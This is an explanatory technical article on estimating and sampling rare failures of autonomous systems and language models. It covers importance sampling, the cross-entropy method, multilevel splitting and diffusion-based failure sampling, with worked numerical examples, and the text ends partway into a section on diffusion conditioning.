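# Finding rare failures by repeatedly retraining a generative model on its highest-scoring samples

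## Rare failures and the cost of finding them by chance

Engineers test autopilots, self-driving cars and language models by running them on many inputs and counting the failures. The more reliable the system, the more runs this takes. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) simulated an F-16 fighter with an automatic system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, levels the wings and pulls up. They started the aircraft at 600 feet with its nose 30 degrees down, and added random errors to the system's readings of orientation and rotation. The aircraft crashed in about one of every nine thousand runs. They did ten million runs, which would take one processor core 4.7 days. A simulated lunar lander in the same study missed its landing pad in about one of every 1.8 million runs.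 Random testing of the lander took two billion runs, or 520 days on one core.

A generative model can shorten the search. The model generates test cases (for the F-16, sequences of sensor errors). The tester runs the system on each one, scores how close it came to failing, and retrains the model on the best-scoring fraction. The retrained model generates cases nearer to failure, and the cycle repeats. If the search works, failures that chance would almost never produce become a large share of the model's output. This is the cross-entropy method with a neural network in place of a simple distribution. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, date the original method to 1999 and say its purpose was to compute very small probabilities, say below 10⁻⁴.

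### Terms

The system under test is the one that might fail, such as a flight controller, a driving policy, or a language model. The generator is the generative model that proposes test cases, and only the generator changes from round to round. The two are easy to confuse when the system under test is also a generative model.

A test case, written x, fixes the random part of one run. For the F-16, it is a list of 1,200 numbers, the errors in six readings at 200 moments. For a language model, it can be a prompt. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes prompts by filling the blanks of a school mathematics problem with different names and numbers. The reference distribution p₀(x) gives the probability of each test case in ordinary use, before any retraining. Somebody has to choose this distribution, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of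 Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) names expert knowledge and recorded data as the sources. A bad choice makes every probability calculated from it unreliable. If real sensors err more than the simulated ones, for example, the estimate of one crash in nine thousand is too low.

The score S(x) measures how close x brings the system to failure, and the system fails when the score reaches a threshold γ. In collision avoidance, the score is usually based on the miss distance, the closest that two vehicles came to each other. Corso and colleagues also describe formal languages for stating a rule and turning it into a number called robustness. One such rule is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Robustness is large when the system is safe and negative once it has broken the rule, so reversing its sign gives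 a score. The score matters because it ranks the cases that pass, and a search that has not yet found a failure has only near misses to guide it.

The failure probability p is the chance that a case from the reference distribution makes the system fail:

p = Σ 1[x fails] · p₀(x),

where 1[x fails] equals 1 if S(x) ≥ γ and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all test cases (an integral, if x is continuous). The failure distribution keeps only the failing cases and rescales their probabilities to sum to one:

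p*(x) ∝ 1[x fails] · p₀(x), that is, p*(x) = 1[x fails] · p₀(x) / p.

A failure that is twice as likely as another under p₀ is still twice as likely under p*. Many systems fail in several separate ways, as a balancing pendulum can topple left or right. Papers call these modes; a plainer name is failure types. A language model may answer the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time, so for language models the probability that x fails replaces 1[x fails] in both formulas.

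### What random testing costs

Suppose a tester draws n cases from p₀ and takes the share that fail as the estimate of p. The standard error of that share is √(p(1−p)/n), which for small p is very nearly √(p/n). Setting this equal to a tolerable error ε and solving for n gives

n ≈ p/ε².

Kim and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to estimate the failure probability of a language model that answers correctly 99.999% of the time. That probability is 10⁻⁵, and estimating it to within 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁻⁵/10⁻¹² = 10⁷ runs. Ten million runs require a lot of compute when the model reasons at length before each answer.

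By the same formula, the error as a fraction of p is 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires 100/p runs and an error of 1% requires 10,000/p. Seeing a single failure takes far fewer runs. The lecture slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) give the number as 1/p. This is an average, and after 1/p runs there is still a 37% chance of having seen no failures.

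| Failure probability | Runs to expect one failure | Runs for 10% error | Runs for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ |

The bottom row matters in practice because a system that handles a billion requests will produce a failure of probability 10⁻⁸ about ten times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which are too rare for plain sampling to find. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start from the same problem, that rare but severe failures begin to matter when companies deploy these models at scale.

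Formal verification can avoid sampling by proving that no disturbance can cause a failure. But it needs a mathematical description of the system, and Corso and colleagues judge that it often scales badly to large systems. Random testing only requires running the system, and it produces each type of failure as often as p₀ dictates. Delecki and colleagues did those two billion lander runs for this reason, to collect a thousand genuine failures to compare their generator against. This comparison isn't possible when failures are too rare to collect such a set.

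### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the standard way to get more failures per run and still recover the right probability. The tester draws cases from some other distribution q, under which failures are common, and multiplies each failure by an importance weight, p₀(x)/q(x), which undoes the exaggeration. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ 1[xᵢ fails] · p₀(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose a hypothetical autopilot has only three possible test cases. Ordinary sensor noise is harmless, but a steady error to the left or right causes a crash.

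| Test case | Probability under p₀ | Outcome | Probability under q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 0.9999 | passes | 0.50 | about 2 |
| Steady error, left | 0.00008 | crashes | 0.25 | 0.00032 |
| Steady error, right | 0.00002 | crashes | 0.25 | 0.00008 |

The true failure probability is 0.0001. If 1,000 draws from q contain 260 left errors and 240 right ones, the estimate is (260 × 0.00032 + 240 × 0.00008)/1,000 = 0.000102, with a standard error of about 4% of the true probability. Random testing would need about 5.8 million runs for the same precision.

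The estimate is correct on average only if q gives some probability to every case that can fail. Suppose q proposed left errors half the time and never proposed right errors. The estimate would converge to 0.00008, which is a fifth too low, and drawing more samples from the same q would make it look more precise without correcting it.

A q that covers everything can still be a bad choice. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, estimates the chance that a ten-task software project, which takes about 18 days on average, runs past 70. Random simulation produced such a delay twice in 10,000 runs. Owen first tried making every task four times slower. A single sample then carried 43% of the total weight, and the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², was 4.9 out of 10,000. In other words, the whole exercise was worth about five equally weighted samples. Slowing only the four tasks that hold up the entire project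 worked far better: 200,000 samples gave a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, a precision that would cost random simulation roughly 250 million runs. (The two early hits in 10,000 had been luck. They overstated the probability sixfold.)

The problem gets worse as test cases get longer, because the weight of a case with many independent parts is a product of many ratios. If 1,200 ratios are each off by 1% in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of about 150,000. One common safeguard is a defensive mixture, in which the tester draws a fixed share of cases from p₀ itself. If that share is a tenth, for example, no weight can exceed ten.

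The ideal q is the failure distribution, p*. Every sample drawn from p* is a failure with weight exactly p, so a single draw would give p with no error. But writing down p* requires dividing by p, the number the tester is trying to find, so the tester must instead find a q close to p*.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence and maximum likelihood

The usual measure of how close is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

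D(p*‖q) = Σ p*(x) ln[p*(x)/q(x)].

The divergence D(p*‖q) is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. In the invented autopilot, p* gives the left error 0.8 and the right error 0.2. The divergence is 0.89 for the q in the table and 9.21 for the reference distribution, where it always equals ln(1/p). It is infinite for a generator that never proposes the right error. The order of the arguments matters because D(p*‖q) penalises missing a failure, while the swapped version penalises wasting a run. Under the swapped version, a generator that proposes only left errors scores 0.22, and any generator that ever proposes a harmless case scores infinity. Owen cites a theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples importance sampling needs grows roughly as the exponential of D(p*‖q). For the reference distribution, that is e^9.21, or 10,000, which is 1/p. The constants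 in the theorem are huge, so it is only a guide to how the number of samples grows.

Minimising this divergence is ordinary model training. Only the term with ln q(x) depends on the generator, so minimising D(p*‖q) means maximising the average of ln q(x) over true failures. Given a collection of failures, this is maximum-likelihood fitting, which chooses the parameters that make the collection most probable. Kroese and colleagues show that for simple distributions the solution is an explicit weighted average, and for a neural network gradient descent finds it approximately. The weights are needed because the tester's failures came from q, not p*. In the sample above, an unweighted fit would give the left and right errors probabilities of 52% and 48%, while a fit with importance weights gives 81% and 19%, close to the true 80% and 20%. Fitting requires some failures to begin with, so the retraining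 loop starts with near misses.

### How the generators produce samples

A diffusion model generates samples by removing noise. To train one, developers add Gaussian noise to real examples in many small steps until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to reverse the steps. To generate a sample, the network starts from fresh noise and removes it one step at a time. For the F-16, each sample is a list of 1,200 sensor errors. Developers can also train the network to take a target score as an extra input. Importance weights require each sample's probability q(x), which takes additional work to compute because the model does not produce it with the sample.

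A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, then draws one. The probability of the whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so q(x) is easy to compute. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same product when the language model is itself the system under test. In that setting, the prompt stays fixed, the test case is the completion, and the model's own output probabilities are the reference distribution.

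### Three different goals

People use methods of this kind for three purposes, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

The most modest goal is to find any failure at all. Engineers call this falsification, and *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) presents it as the application of its method. One crash proves that a controller has a fault, and is often enough to start fixing it. The natural measure is the generator's failure rate, the share of its samples that cause failure. This is different from the system's failure probability, though the two are easy to confuse. The trained generator of Delecki and colleagues crashes the F-16 in about 69% of its samples, but training it did not change the autopilot's failure probability, which is still 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

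A more demanding goal is to sample every failure type in its true proportion, which means sampling from p*. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, object that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely one. A generator that proposes only left errors has a failure rate of 100% but never finds the right-hand fault. To detect such omissions, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports density and coverage alongside the failure rate, as do Delecki and colleagues. Both measures use a neighbourhood around each true failure that extends to its k-th nearest true failure (the fifth, in the F-16 study). Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated sample. Density is the average number of neighbourhoods that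 a generated sample falls into, divided by k. It is high when the samples lie where true failures are concentrated, and it can exceed 1.

A regulator may need an estimate of p itself, as may a company deciding whether a language model is reliable enough to release. The samples need not be in their true proportions, because the weights correct for this, and the q in the table works well with its even split. But the estimate requires p₀(x) and q(x) for each failing sample, and the DiffTilt paper notes that realistic testing pipelines for autonomous systems rarely have an explicit likelihood model. The samples must also include every important failure type. The left-only generator misses one and gives every sample the same weight, 0.00008, so its estimate is wrong by a fifth even though its computed standard error is zero.

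## The retraining loop and the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method moves from near misses to failures in stages. The tester fits the generator to the best-scoring tenth of a sample, then draws new cases from the refitted generator. These cases generally score higher, and their best tenth scores higher still. The tester refits the generator to that tenth and repeats the process until the best tenth consists of real failures.

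### One round, step by step

The tester chooses a number of samples per round, N, and an elite fraction, ρ. The reference distribution serves as the first generator, so q₀ = p₀. Round t then goes as follows:

1. Draw N test cases from the current generator, qₜ₋₁.
2. Run the system under test on each case and record the score.
3. Sort the scores and set the threshold γₜ at the lowest score in the top ρN. If that is above the failure level γ, set γₜ = γ instead.
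4. Keep every case that scores at least γₜ. These are the elite samples.
5. Fit a new generator, qₜ, to the elites by maximum likelihood.
6. Stop if γₜ = γ. Otherwise, begin round t + 1.

To estimate the failure probability, a tester then draws one larger sample from the last generator and applies importance weights. Kroese's *Cross-Entropy Method* gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for ρ and suggests, for example, 1,000 samples per round and 100,000 in the final sample.

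The method is easiest to follow on a small problem from *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* by de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005). Five links of random length connect point A to point B, and the "failure" is a shortest route of length 2 or more, which happens about 1.3 times in 100,000. Each link's length follows an exponential distribution, and the generator has the same form, so the only things that change from round to round are the five average lengths. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the search went like this:

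| Round | Threshold | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.42 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.90 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

By round 5, at least a tenth of the samples had a shortest route of 2 or more, so the threshold stopped rising at 2. The search made links 1 and 2 several times longer but barely changed link 3, which suggests that link 3 rarely decides the shortest route. A final 100,000 samples gave an estimated probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of 3%. Random sampling needed 100 million samples for the same precision.

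### Where the refit comes from

The fit in step 5 is a way of minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p*‖q), which amounts to maximising the average of ln q(x) over true failures. Write q_θ for a generator with parameters θ, which could be five average lengths or the millions of weights in a neural network. Substituting p*(x) = 1[S(x) ≥ γ] · p₀(x)/p and dropping the constant 1/p leaves this problem:

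maximise over θ: Σ 1[S(x) ≥ γ] · p₀(x) · ln q_θ(x).

The tester can't add this up over all possible cases, but can estimate it from samples of the current generator, with the importance weight w(x) = p₀(x)/qₜ₋₁(x):

maximise over θ: (1/N) Σ 1[S(xᵢ) ≥ γ] · w(xᵢ) · ln q_θ(xᵢ).

This is a weighted log-likelihood of the failures in the sample. Early rounds usually produce no failures, so every term is zero and all generators score the same. Replacing γ with γₜ fixes this, because at least ρN samples always reach γₜ. Each round then targets the reference distribution restricted to cases that score at least γₜ, which is an easier target than p*. For exponential distributions, the solution is the weighted average of the elites, and de Boer and colleagues computed each row of their table this way.

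The hard cut-off wastes information, since 90% of the runs affect the new generator only by helping to set the threshold. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) describes an improved version that replaces the yes-or-no indicator with a smooth curve. All N samples then contribute to the fit, and those closer to failure get more weight.

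### With weights and without

Reuven Rubinstein, who developed the method, soon noticed that it could also solve optimisation problems. The optimisation version is nearly identical, but it has no importance weights and no failure level. It keeps raising the threshold until the scores stop improving.

De Boer and colleagues illustrate the cross-entropy method with a hidden string of ten binary digits, scoring each guess by the number of digits it gets right. They started with each digit equally likely to be 0 or 1, drew 50 guesses per round and refitted the ten probabilities to the best five. The thresholds in the first three rounds were 7, 9 and 10, and after the third round the generator produced only the hidden string. De Boer and colleagues point out that weights would be meaningless here, because the 50–50 starting point was arbitrary and there is no reason to correct back to it. But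 in failure testing, p₀ describes how people use the system, so the correction matters.

Retraining a generative model on its elites usually means ordinary training, with every elite weighted equally. This is the update used in the optimisation version of the cross-entropy method, even when the search starts from p₀ and stops at the failure level.

| | Estimation version | Optimisation version | Ordinary retraining on elites |
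|---|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution | p₀ | arbitrary | usually p₀ |
| Elites | weighted by p₀/qₜ₋₁ | unweighted | unweighted |
| Threshold | stops at γ | keeps rising | the tester chooses |
| Aim | a generator close to p* | the highest-scoring case | more failures |

Without weights, each round treats the last generator as the new reference distribution, so inaccuracies accumulate. If the generator for the invented autopilot drifts to an even split of left and right errors, nothing in later unweighted rounds corrects it toward the true 80–20 split.

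### The ideal loop

There is still a good argument for leaving out the weights, which comes from imagining the loop without any errors. Suppose the tester can draw unlimited samples, every fit is exact, and no two cases have the same score. In round 1, the elites are the top ρ share of the reference distribution. An exact fit reproduces them, so q₁ is p₀ restricted to that share and rescaled. In round 2 the elites are the top ρ share of q₁, which is the top ρ² share of p₀. The restriction never changes the relative probabilities of the cases that remain. After t rounds,

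qₜ(x) = 1[S(x) ≥ γₜ] · p₀(x)/ρᵗ,

where γₜ is the score that a share ρᵗ of the reference distribution reaches. In this loop, all samples of a given round have the same importance weight, ρᵗ⁻¹, so a weighted fit and an unweighted one give the same answer. The weights only matter when the fit is imperfect or the sample is small.

The generator produces nothing but failures once ρᵗ is no larger than p. Taking logarithms, the number of rounds is

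t = ln(p)/ln(ρ), rounded up.

For p = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.1, that is 13.8/2.3, or six rounds. (In the network example the formula gives 4.9, and the search took five.) A smaller elite fraction takes fewer rounds but leaves fewer examples to fit:

| ρ | Rounds for p = 10⁻⁶ | Elites per round, if N = 1,000 | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 500 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 100 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 10 | 3,000 |

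Random testing takes a million runs on average to find a failure with probability p = 10⁻⁶. With retraining, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so a failure a thousand times rarer adds only three rounds if each round keeps the top 10% of samples (ρ = 0.1). This slow growth is the method's main attraction, but it depends on the model fitting the kept samples well in each round.

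### Why the threshold should stop at the failure level

Suppose p is 3 × 10⁻⁶. After five ideal rounds, the generator covers the top 10⁻⁵ of the reference distribution, and 30% of its samples fail. The top tenth would now leave out most of the failures, so the cap in step 3 keeps all of them. The sixth fit then gives exactly the failure distribution. From then on every sample is an elite, so further rounds don't change the distribution.

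Without the cap, the seventh round keeps only the most extreme tenth of what the sixth produced, and each later round again keeps only the top tenth. The generator still has a failure rate of 100%, but it covers a smaller and smaller part of the failures. In the autopilot example, suppose that crashes from right errors happen at higher speed and therefore score higher. After four rounds with the cap, the generator produces left and right errors in the true ratio of 80 to 20. One more round without the cap removes the left errors, although they cause most of the crashes. An uncapped search is useful for finding the worst possible crash, but it is a bad way to find out how a system usually fails.

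The cap requires a known failure level. When there isn't one, the tester can define failure as the worst few percent of ordinary cases. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) did this to give a learning agent more practice on hard tasks. In one test, the agent crosses a bridge made slippery by rain, and the sampler can change the average rainfall. They used the weighted version and re-estimated the cut-off for the worst 1% of ordinary tasks as the agent improved. All tasks beyond that cut-off counted as elites, so the sampler was not pushed toward ever heavier rain. The method can also draw a fixed share of tasks from the reference distribution. In all 18 comparisons on simulated walking and running robots, with a cut-off of 5%, the extra practice improved results on the hardest tasks. Greenberg and colleagues expected fast convergence because each round takes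 the tail of the previous tail, but they note that the theory does not guarantee it.

### What an imperfect fit does

A one-dimensional example shows how far a real loop can depart from the ideal one. In *Generalized Cross-entropy Methods with Applications to Rare-event Simulation and Optimization*, Botev, Kroese and Taimre (2007) consider test cases that are single numbers drawn from an exponential distribution, with numbers above a set level counted as failures. If the mean is 1 and the failure level is 13.8, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁶ and true failures average 14.8. The generator is also exponential, so retraining can change its mean but can't stop it from producing small numbers, and it never matches the failure distribution exactly.

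With weights, unlimited samples and ρ = 0.1, their formulas give thresholds of 2.3, 7.6 and 13.8. The search takes three rounds instead of six because each exponential spreads well beyond the elites it was fitted to. The final generator has the correct mean of 14.8 and a failure rate of 39%, and more rounds don't change either value.

Without weights, the search also reaches the failure level in three rounds, but the mean is already 24.7. Each further round raises it by 13.8, even though the threshold is fixed. After ten more rounds the average proposed number is 163, which would almost never occur in practice. If the generator could represent the failure distribution exactly, its mean would have stopped rising. So capping the threshold isn't enough to keep an unweighted search close to realistic failures, and a tester who leaves out the weights should also stop early or use a generator flexible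 enough to fit the failure distribution well.

In Botev and colleagues' example, the relative error of the exponential generator's estimate grows as failures get rarer, even with the best possible mean. An exponential that starts at 13.8 instead of zero would have no error. They conclude that fixed families of distributions are often too rigid, and propose building the generator from many small bumps instead. Neural networks later offered another way to make the generator flexible.

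### From simple distributions to neural networks

Engineers tested vehicles with rare-event methods well before they had neural generators. Corso and colleagues survey importance sampling and other black-box methods, with applications to aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. Early cross-entropy studies of driving used simple two-dimensional simulations of lane changes and car following. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) instead used a realistic simulation of a Californian motorway, with six vehicles and a neural network driving the one under test. They fitted p₀ to recorded traffic. Each test case consisted of about 500 numbers, including starting positions, speeds, and 404 weights of the network that controlled the other drivers. The score measured, in seconds, how close the car came to a collision.

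O'Kelly and colleagues used the weighted version, with Beta and Gaussian distributions as the generator. The generator learned to box the car in and to speed up the vehicles behind it by 20%. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random testing, far fewer than the ideal loop would produce. For the rarest events in the study, which had a probability of about 10⁻⁵, a tenfold increase still gives only one event in about 8,000 runs. One reason for the shortfall is that importance weights become numerically unstable with so many dimensions. To keep them manageable, the researchers allowed the average of each of the 404 weights to move by at most 0.01.

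The number of runs saved also depends on whether the training runs are included. In one comparison, 100,000 samples from the trained generator gave a standard error of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 14.1 × 10⁻⁶ for 100,000 random runs. But training had taken up to 500,000 runs, and using all 600,000 for random testing would have given an error of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. The comparison was more favorable for a second, camera-based driving system, where training took only 20,000 runs.

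A neural generator can represent much more complicated sets of failures than a Gaussian can, but fitting it no longer has an exact solution. Instead, gradient descent raises the likelihood of the elites step by step until the tester decides to stop. Too few steps leave the generator close to its previous state, and too many make it memorise the elites. De Boer and colleagues recommend more samples per round than the generator has parameters, often five to ten times as many. For a network with a million parameters, that would mean millions of runs per round, too many for the method to be useful.

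Testers therefore usually continue training from the previous round's network, called a warm start, instead of starting again. Training on a hundred elites then only has to adjust a model that already produces plausible cases. The warm start also slows the search, because the new generator still tends to produce some of the same kinds of cases as the old one. The classical method similarly uses smoothing, which mixes the newly fitted parameters with the previous ones. De Boer and colleagues found that giving the new parameters 40% to 90% of the weight worked best.

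When simulations are limited, a tester can also pool samples from several rounds and choose elites from the whole pool, whereas the standard loop discards its samples after each round. *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization* (Moss, 2020) goes further and fits a fast statistical model to all the scores from a round, then uses it to predict the scores of ten times as many new cases. The best of these join the elites. On a test function with many misleading peaks, this made the search less likely to settle on the wrong peak for the same number of real evaluations. However, the generator then trains on cases chosen by predicted scores, which may be wrong where there is little data.

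The importance weights can also be hard to compute, as they are for diffusion models, and testers who retrain those models often leave the weights out. This is one reason for the interest in normalizing flows, neural networks that turn random noise into a sample through a chain of reversible steps. Because every step is reversible, the exact probability of the sample can be computed. *A Flow-Based Generative Model for Rare-Event Simulation* (2023) trains a flow to approximate the failure distribution and estimates p from its samples. *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (2023) trains one through a sequence of easier events that ends with the real failure, much like the rising threshold. Across ten test problems, its estimates were more accurate than those of six other methods and took fewer runs. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026)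 combines several flows in one generator.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting uses the same rising thresholds but trains no model. The tester starts with, say, 1,000 cases from p₀, discards the 900 with the lowest scores, and copies the other hundred until there are 1,000 again. Small random changes then make the copies different from each other. The tester rejects any change that takes a case below the threshold. Other changes go through with a probability that depends on how likely the old and new cases are under p₀. With enough changes, the set follows the reference distribution restricted to cases above the threshold, which is what the ideal loop produces. The tester then raises the threshold and repeats. (One common variant goes by the name of subset simulation.)

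The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions kept at each level and the fraction of the last set that fails. If each of five levels keeps a tenth of the cases and 30% of the last set fails, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁶. Each fraction estimates a ratio of two probabilities under p₀, so the calculation does not require q(x). Multiplying these fractions is unsafe with a retrained generator because it assumes that each set of samples follows the restricted reference distribution, which a fitted model only approximates.

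After several levels of splitting, the 1,000 cases may descend from a handful of ancestors and look much alike. Because splitting makes small changes to existing cases, it may also never get from one failure type to another if all the cases in between are safe. A generator draws each case independently, so it can switch between failure types it has learned. After training, it can also produce new failures without further runs of the system. Splitting is better when the tester mainly wants the failure probability and doesn't trust the generator's fit, but a generator is more useful for getting a steady supply of failures to study.

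### The same loop in language-model training

Developers also use this loop to make language models better at their tasks. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) adapts the cross-entropy method to train language models on tasks that take many steps, such as solving a puzzle or searching for an answer. The generator is the model being improved, and there is no separate system under test. The score is the model's reward for completing the task, so the loop selects for good behaviour instead of failures. The paper uses the optimisation version of the method, without importance weights.

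Long attempts take a lot of compute, so the method keeps recent ones in a replay buffer, which drops the oldest attempt when a new one arrives. For each update, the method draws random batches of C attempts from the buffer and selects the best K from each. It then trains the model to make the selected attempts more likely. If a single batch contains the whole buffer, this is the standard cross-entropy method with ρ = K/C.

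Small batches soften the cut-off, because a mediocre attempt can win if it lands in a weak batch. In a large buffer, suppose a share u of the attempts is better than a given one. Compared with an attempt drawn at random, its weight in training is

(C/K) × the probability that fewer than K of its C − 1 rivals beat it,

where each rival beats it with probability u. The best attempt always wins, so its weight is C/K. A larger K spreads the weight towards worse attempts. A larger C with the same ratio K/C makes the cut-off sharper. With K = 1 and C = 5 a median attempt has a weight of 0.31, while with K = 10 and C = 50 its weight is practically zero.

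De Vries and colleagues tested three values of K with C = 5 on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. They compared the results with two standard training methods, PPO and GRPO. PPO trains a second model to predict rewards, and GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, eight in this experiment.

| K (C = 5) | Weight of the best attempt | Weight of a median attempt | Result on Sokoban |
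|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.31 | similar to PPO and GRPO |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.78 | similar to PPO and GRPO |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.15 | collapsed after about 40% success |

The collapse came from ties, because an attempt at Sokoban either succeeds or fails. When a batch has fewer than three successes, failed attempts fill the remaining places among the winners, and the model learns to imitate them. If 40% of the attempts in the buffer are successes, this happens in 68% of batches. On average, about 63% of the winners are still successes, so the ideal loop would keep improving. De Vries and colleagues attribute the collapse to small samples. As successes become rarer, more failures get into the training data, which makes successes rarer still. They expect larger batches and buffers to reduce the problem but slow learning.

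De Vries and colleagues trained a small model with K = 1 and C = 4 on a question-answering task with a search tool. It answered 35.5% of more than 50,000 test questions correctly, compared with 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO. The GRPO and PPO figures come from an earlier study, so the researchers claim only that their method matches the other two. Their method has a practical advantage because it needs neither a second model nor repeated attempts from the same starting point. Such attempts are hard to arrange when an agent works on a live system.

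Choosing winners by rank also works less well when rewards are noisy, because some winners are merely lucky. De Vries and colleagues tested their rank-based method on a choice between a reliably good option and a worse one with highly variable rewards. As the noise grew, the method chose the good option less often, until its choices were random. But ranking also prevents a single enormous reward from dominating the training. In a test with occasional extreme rewards, GRPO failed to find the best option, while the rank-based method remained stable.

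## Diffusion models retrained on near-failures

Delecki and colleagues got their F-16 and lunar-lander results with Diffusion-based Failure Sampling (DiFS), which uses a diffusion model as the generator in the retraining loop. The network also takes a desired robustness as input. Robustness is lower for cases closer to failure, and the system fails when robustness drops to a set level, r_fail. The tester can therefore request a failure or a near miss of a given severity.

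### The algorithm, line by line

1. Draw N test cases from the reference distribution, run the system on each, and record the robustness.
2. Set the threshold so that a share ρ of the batch lies at or below it. If that is lower than r_fail, use r_fail.
3. Train the diffusion model on the whole batch, with each case paired with its robustness. The model now roughly imitates p₀.
4. If the threshold has reached r_fail, stop. Otherwise, draw N targets uniformly between r_fail and the threshold.
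5. Generate one case for each target, run the system on it, and record the robustness it really has.
6. Set a new threshold from these N values, as in step 2.
7. Add all N cases to the dataset. Continue training the network on every case collected so far, from any round, whose robustness is at or below the old threshold. Go back to step 4.

Step 4 is a compromise. Requesting only failures would force the network to guess in a region where it has almost no data, so DiFS spreads its requests over everything between the threshold and failure. In step 5, each case enters the dataset with its measured robustness, so a case that misses its target still has a correct label. And step 7 keeps old samples, which the standard cross-entropy method throws away. Delecki and colleagues keep them because the network has to learn a whole range of robustness levels, not just the latest one. (How much old data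 a loop should keep is a question for the convergence theory.)

The simplest of their test problems, which they adapted from *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), illustrates a first round. A test case is a pair of independent standard Gaussian numbers, x₀ and x₁, and its robustness is 3 minus the smaller of |x₀| and x₁. A test case fails when its robustness is zero or less, so the failures fill two corners of the plane, where x₁ is at least 3 and x₀ is either at least 3 or at most −3.

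With ρ = 0.5, the first threshold is 3.0, because x₁ is positive in half of all cases. The targets for the next batch then range from 0 to 3. But in a batch of 10,000 random cases, the one nearest to failure typically has a robustness of about 0.55, so nearly a fifth of the targets are more severe than anything in the network's training data, and the network has to extrapolate.

### Fewer rounds than the ideal loop

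The ideal loop would take ln(p)/ln(ρ) rounds, so the comparison requires the correct failure probability p. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, so the toy problem's failure probability is 2 × 0.00135², or 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. The published table has 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, about ten times too high. An earlier version of the paper, *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024), gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the later exponent is probably a typing error.

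At a failure probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.5, the ideal loop needs 19 rounds. DiFS needed an average of 4.0 rounds over five random seeds. It needed 8.0 when Delecki and colleagues removed the robustness input.

DiFS can take fewer rounds than the ideal loop because its thresholds depend on the robustness values the tester requests. If the network met every target exactly, the robustness values in a round would be spread evenly between zero and the old threshold. The threshold would then halve each round, from 3 to 1.5, 0.75, 0.38 and 0.19, however rare failures are. It would never reach zero this way, but the real loop finishes because generated cases overshoot their targets. The ideal loop can only move to levels its current sample already contains, so with ρ = 0.5 each round doubles the rarity it has reached. DiFS increased rarity by a factor of about 23 per round over its four rounds.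 The drawback is that the network extrapolates its samples at the new levels, so they may be inaccurate.

Without the robustness input, retraining took eight rounds, which is still less than half of 19. This is probably because the model's samples spread beyond the elites it was fitted to, as the exponential generator's did.

Conditioning also improved the samples slightly. Density rose from 0.950 to 0.998, and the generator's failure rate rose from 83% to 90%. Coverage rose from 0.796 to 0.839, but this comparison is doubtful because the main results of the earlier version list a coverage of 0.980 for what looks like the same trained model, with identical density and failure rate. One of the two coverage figures for that model is probably wrong.

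### Why conditioning can replace importance weights

DiFS uses no importance weights, but there is reason to expect it to drift less than other unweighted loops. The argument below is inferred from the algorithm, and Delecki and colleagues don't make it.

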